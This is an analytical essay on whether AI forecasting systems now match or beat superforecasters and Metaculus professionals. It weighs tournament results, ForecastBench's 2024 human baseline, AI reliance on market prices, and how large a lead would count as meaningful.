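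The Metaculus Cup is open to both people and AI systems. In spring 2026, humans took the top two places and an AI from the company Preseen came third. In July, according to Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, Metaculus users put the chance of a bot winning the summer cup at 15%. AI systems took the top two places in that cup, according to *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, October 2026).

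The summer result is less decisive than it looks. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI held five of the top ten places in late August. If those ten had been equally skilled, an AI would have won half the time, and AIs would have taken both top places 22% of the time. The result is therefore roughly what we would expect if the best machines and the best human entrants were equally good. De Neufville, who works with Preseen and might be expected to play up its success, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches. A run of AI wins would be stronger evidence, because evenly matched sides would produce five in a row only about once in 32 times.

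### ForecastBench and its 2024 baseline

ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test, has two kinds of question. Software writes the dataset questions from series such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflict, and the market questions come from forecasting sites and prediction markets. The institute considers market questions in some ways a better test of human-like skill, because they often require judgment about a one-off event, while dataset questions reward looking up a lot of data.

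AI matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026. On 16 July the institute announced that several systems had probably reached parity overall, and that one from Cassi AI was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. By then 17 entries also ranked above the superforecasters in a preliminary table for dataset questions.

The institute tested whether the leading systems were still behind overall. The one-sided p-value was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. If Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed one would appear about 41% of the time. None of these results rules out equal accuracy, but a p-value of 0.14 is only weak evidence for it. The institute says only that the results fit parity better than they fit an AI lead.

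Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, describes a scale on which a perfect forecaster scores 100 and someone who always says 50% scores 50. Superforecasters score 68.9, the best specialised AI 68.8, ordinary people 62.8 and general-purpose language models a little over 61. The index is based on the square root of a Brier score, so 68.9 corresponds to a Brier score of roughly 0.097 on the 0 to 1 scale, and 62.8 to roughly 0.138. Harford calls the superforecasters' level "a lot better than guesswork and a lot worse than omniscience", but some of the distance from 68.9 to 100 is irreducible error.

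Good Judgment Inc, the superforecasters' company, objected a week later in *Not So Fast*. It pointed out that the human forecasts date from a single exercise in July 2024, in which superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers. The AI forecasters have been answering other questions since. The institute adjusts for the difficulty of the questions, but concedes that this extrapolation becomes less reliable over time.

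The difference in questions and the lack of teamwork are both serious problems. The age of the forecasts helps defenders of a human limit less. If superforecasters would do better today than in 2024 on equally difficult questions, they weren't at the limit in 2024, unless better information has since become available to everyone.

Good Judgment also doubts that the market questions are much of a test of judgment. The institute's own examples include whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about geopolitics, so questions about a footballer's goals or Tesla's deliveries don't test it directly.

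Superforecasters had expected AI to need longer. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* discusses a survey from early 2026 in which their median date for AI beating the benchmark was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. Several superforecasters added that an AI win might not mean much, partly because so many systems compete that one would eventually beat the benchmark by chance. Another thought that the last bit of improvement would be "brutally hard" for AI. AI systems have since made most of that improvement, though they haven't clearly gone further.

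The institute planned a new round of superforecasts for autumn 2026, which would put people and machines on the same questions again. Harford wrote in October that the institute was gathering more human forecasts. Good Judgment says the new round would merely "reset the clock" if superforecasters again worked alone and didn't update their forecasts. Alexander's November essay, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, still cites the July announcement as evidence of parity.

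### How much the machines borrow from markets

For each market question, ForecastBench gives entrants the market's price from ten days before the forecasts are due. An entrant can therefore get a respectable score by repeating that price. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a post on Nuño Sempere's forum, examined whether any of 527 entries improved on the market. It found that 442 were significantly worse than the market. None was significantly better after a correction for the number of tests, which was needed because a few entries would look good by luck.

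Cassi and the superforecasters came closest. Cassi's Brier score was 0.022 better than the market's and the superforecasters' was 0.017 better, on the 0 to 1 scale. Considered alone, each result would be statistically significant, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus argues that they can be considered alone because other people had singled out both before the analysis. This argument is fair for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark from the beginning, but less convincing for Cassi, which the Forecasting Research Institute had singled out because it ranked so high on much the same data.

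Dominus describes the test as a comparison with the price that entrants were shown, but the scoring uses the price on the day forecasts were due. That later price was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084, so an entrant could have improved on the price it was shown and still failed the test. This makes the result slightly less damning than it sounds, though most entries also score no better than the earlier price.

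The institute's own baseline models scored 51.5 on market questions without the market price, barely better than always saying 50%. With the price they scored 68.1, but repeating it unchanged would have scored 70.9. These are not the best AI forecasters, and specialised systems can look up prices for themselves. Still, a system that mostly follows the market will stop improving at about the market's level, wherever the limit on forecasting is. If many systems did this, the result would look just like the plateau expected from a human limit.

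The superforecasters had access to the same market prices, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." So the human baseline partly reflects market prices too. About half of the market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, which leaves a better forecaster little chance to stand out.

Interest rates provide a small test of whether AI can tell when a market is wrong. The Financial Times compared an AI with the market on the US Federal Reserve's decisions from November 2024 onwards, and the AI did no better or worse. Good Judgment says that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. In its example, from September 2025, they put the chance of a cut at 100% while the market put it in the low 90s. The Fed did cut rates, but a forecast of 100% scores better whenever the event happens, even if the market's estimate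 was the better one, so the example is very weak evidence that superforecasters are more accurate than the market.

### What a tie can reveal about the ceiling

A tie could also mean that human and AI forecasters are both still below the limit and make the same mistakes. For example, Alexander writes that in summer 2026 the top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and an AI then solved one. One such miss could be bad luck, but Alexander says that both have underestimated AI progress every year. At least on questions about AI, a machine that forecasts as well as people may have picked up their errors.

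We can learn more from a tie when the two sides disagree. Suppose that professionals give an event 70%, bots give it 58%, and the two are equally accurate over many such questions. They can't both be right about the probability. If the event happens, their Brier scores are 0.0900 and 0.1764, which average 0.1332, while a forecast of 64%, halfway between them, scores 0.1296. The midpoint is better by 0.0036, and it would be better by the same amount if the event didn't happen. In general, the improvement is a quarter of the squared difference between the two forecasts:

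((0.70 − 0.58) / 2)² = 0.0036

Even without knowing the true probabilities, we can infer that two equally accurate teams that differ like this must each have at least that much headroom on average, relative to their combined information. The scatter in Metaculus's spring scores suggests that the teams typically differed by about this much, though the calculation is rough because some questions had numerical answers. If so, averaging the two teams' forecasts would have cut their error by around 3%, taking 0.12 as a typical Brier score for professionals. That is a smaller improvement than the GJP achieved with an hour of training, but it would still mean the professionals weren't quite at the limit. Their actual headroom could be much larger, since both teams may overlook the same things.

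De Neufville gives another reason to think that forecasts could still become more accurate after AI ties with the best humans. AI forecasters still make mistakes that developers should be able to fix. The AI forecasters can't read some web pages that people can, they sometimes misapply probability, and they can be too confident in their reasoning. If they match the best humans despite these faults, they should do better once the faults are fixed. The argument is sound, but it doesn't establish how much more accurate they would be.

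He also thinks that AI's main advantage is the amount of work it can do. Preseen's system read Amharic election results in Ethiopian documents for one question and monitored Vatican newsletters for another. He says an AI can do a week of his research in half an hour. If AI forecasters continue only to match people despite this advantage, that will be good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view that speed matters little in forecasting.

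### When the humans also use AI

De Neufville writes that by 2026 top human forecasters were already using AI to find information and supplement their own analysis, so a tie between bots and professionals who use AI is partly a comparison of AI with itself. AI may also give forecasters more help than the "simple automated tools" in Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction.

Professionals' use of AI makes a plateau in accuracy harder to recognise, because Metaculus's head-to-head scores only measure the difference between the two teams. If better AI improves the professionals' forecasts as fast as it improves the bots', the score could stay near zero for years while both teams become much more accurate. The human forecasts in ForecastBench avoid this problem because they date from July 2024, when AI can't have helped superforecasters much. Metaculus's professionals were still well ahead of the bots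 then. Provided the adjustment for difficulty works, this fixed baseline is a good way to test whether machines have passed the level that people reached without them, though it is a poor way to find out who would win today.

Narayanan and Kapoor anticipated some of this in their 2025 guide, when the professionals' latest lead on Metaculus was 20 points. They wrote that advances in AI could improve "both sides of the human-AI comparison we propose", and that AI-enabled research might lead to better training for human forecasters. This is a reasonable expectation about how people will work, but using it to defend the prediction would allow human performance to rise with every improvement in AI.

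*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to their essay, makes that complaint about their broader claim that AI is not more intelligent than people acting with its help, calling the claim approximately true by construction. The reply compares this to chess. Garry Kasparov argued until at least 2017 that a human and a computer together beat the strongest computer, but according to the reply, the human had become useless around 2013.

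The word "simple" makes the forecasting prediction less open to this objection, and a contest could settle what the human contributes. If professionals working with a first-rate AI forecaster beat the same AI alone, they have judgment or information that it lacks. If they don't, the human in an "augmented human" adds nothing to the AI's accuracy.

### How large a lead would be meaningful

The evidence on human forecasters suggests how large an AI's lead should be to count as "meaningfully" outperforming them. An hour of training lowered volunteers' Brier scores by roughly a tenth. An AI lead of that size over professionals would be useful, but small faults that better training might correct could plausibly explain it. Superforecasters' expected error was a third lower than that of trained ordinary teams, and few people would call that difference minor. On ForecastBench, cutting the superforecasters'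 error by a tenth would raise their index from 68.9 to about 70.5, and cutting it by a third would raise it to about 74.6.

A sensible threshold on Metaculus would be a bot lead of ten points that lasted for several seasons. The professionals led by 11 in the first season, and Metaculus counted that as a clear win, so a similar lead for the bots should count too. A ten-point lead means giving about 77% to an outcome that the other side gives 70%. Based on Alexander's figures for the professionals, this would be a difference of roughly 0.024 in Brier score, or a fifth of their error. If AI achieved that with the same information, the professionals must have had room to improve by at least that much.

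Metaculus could allow for poor calibration by fitting a correction to the professionals' forecasts from earlier seasons, applying it to the new forecasts and measuring how much of the lead remains.

With the scatter seen in spring 2026, about 26 questions would give an 80% chance of detecting a true ten-point lead. Detecting a three-point lead would take about 290, and a one-point lead about 2,600. So we can learn fairly quickly from the contests whether AI is far better than the best humans, but a small lead could go undetected for years. The spring results are hard to reconcile with a bot lead of more than 2.4 points, and the summer results with one of more than about six. By this standard, AI has not meaningfully outperformed the professionals, and Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far.

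Critics of the essay mostly expect its claim about forecasting to fail soon, but don't say it already has. *AI is Not Normal Technology* says that some of the essay's other claims, about how much code people would still have to write by hand, have been falsified, but it argues by analogy on forecasting. People's accuracy at predicting protein structure had levelled off at about 40% before AI reached about 90%, so a human plateau needn't be a limit of nature. That is a good warning against reading too much into a plateau, but a protein's structure is largely fixed by its chemistry, while an election result may depend on events that haven't happened yet.

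Alexander relies on the trend. In July he estimated that AI was improving by 0.9 points a month on Metaculus's rating scale, which would take it well past the best humans by mid-2027. But governments ask many conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash, and in November he reported that experts still thought AI was worse at these than top superforecasters.

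A clear AI lead would weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's account of human ability more than their wider thesis. In their guide, they say they expect AI's effects on society to be gradual even if its capabilities advance rapidly, so better machine forecasts wouldn't by themselves refute that thesis.

Good Judgment has proposed a new contest in which people and machines would continuously forecast the same questions over different time horizons. Public and private decision-makers would choose the topics. To test the prediction as Narayanan and Kapoor worded it, the organisers would also need many geopolitical questions and teams of superforecasters who work together using only simple tools. A second set of teams with full access to AI would show how much of any human success came from the machines.
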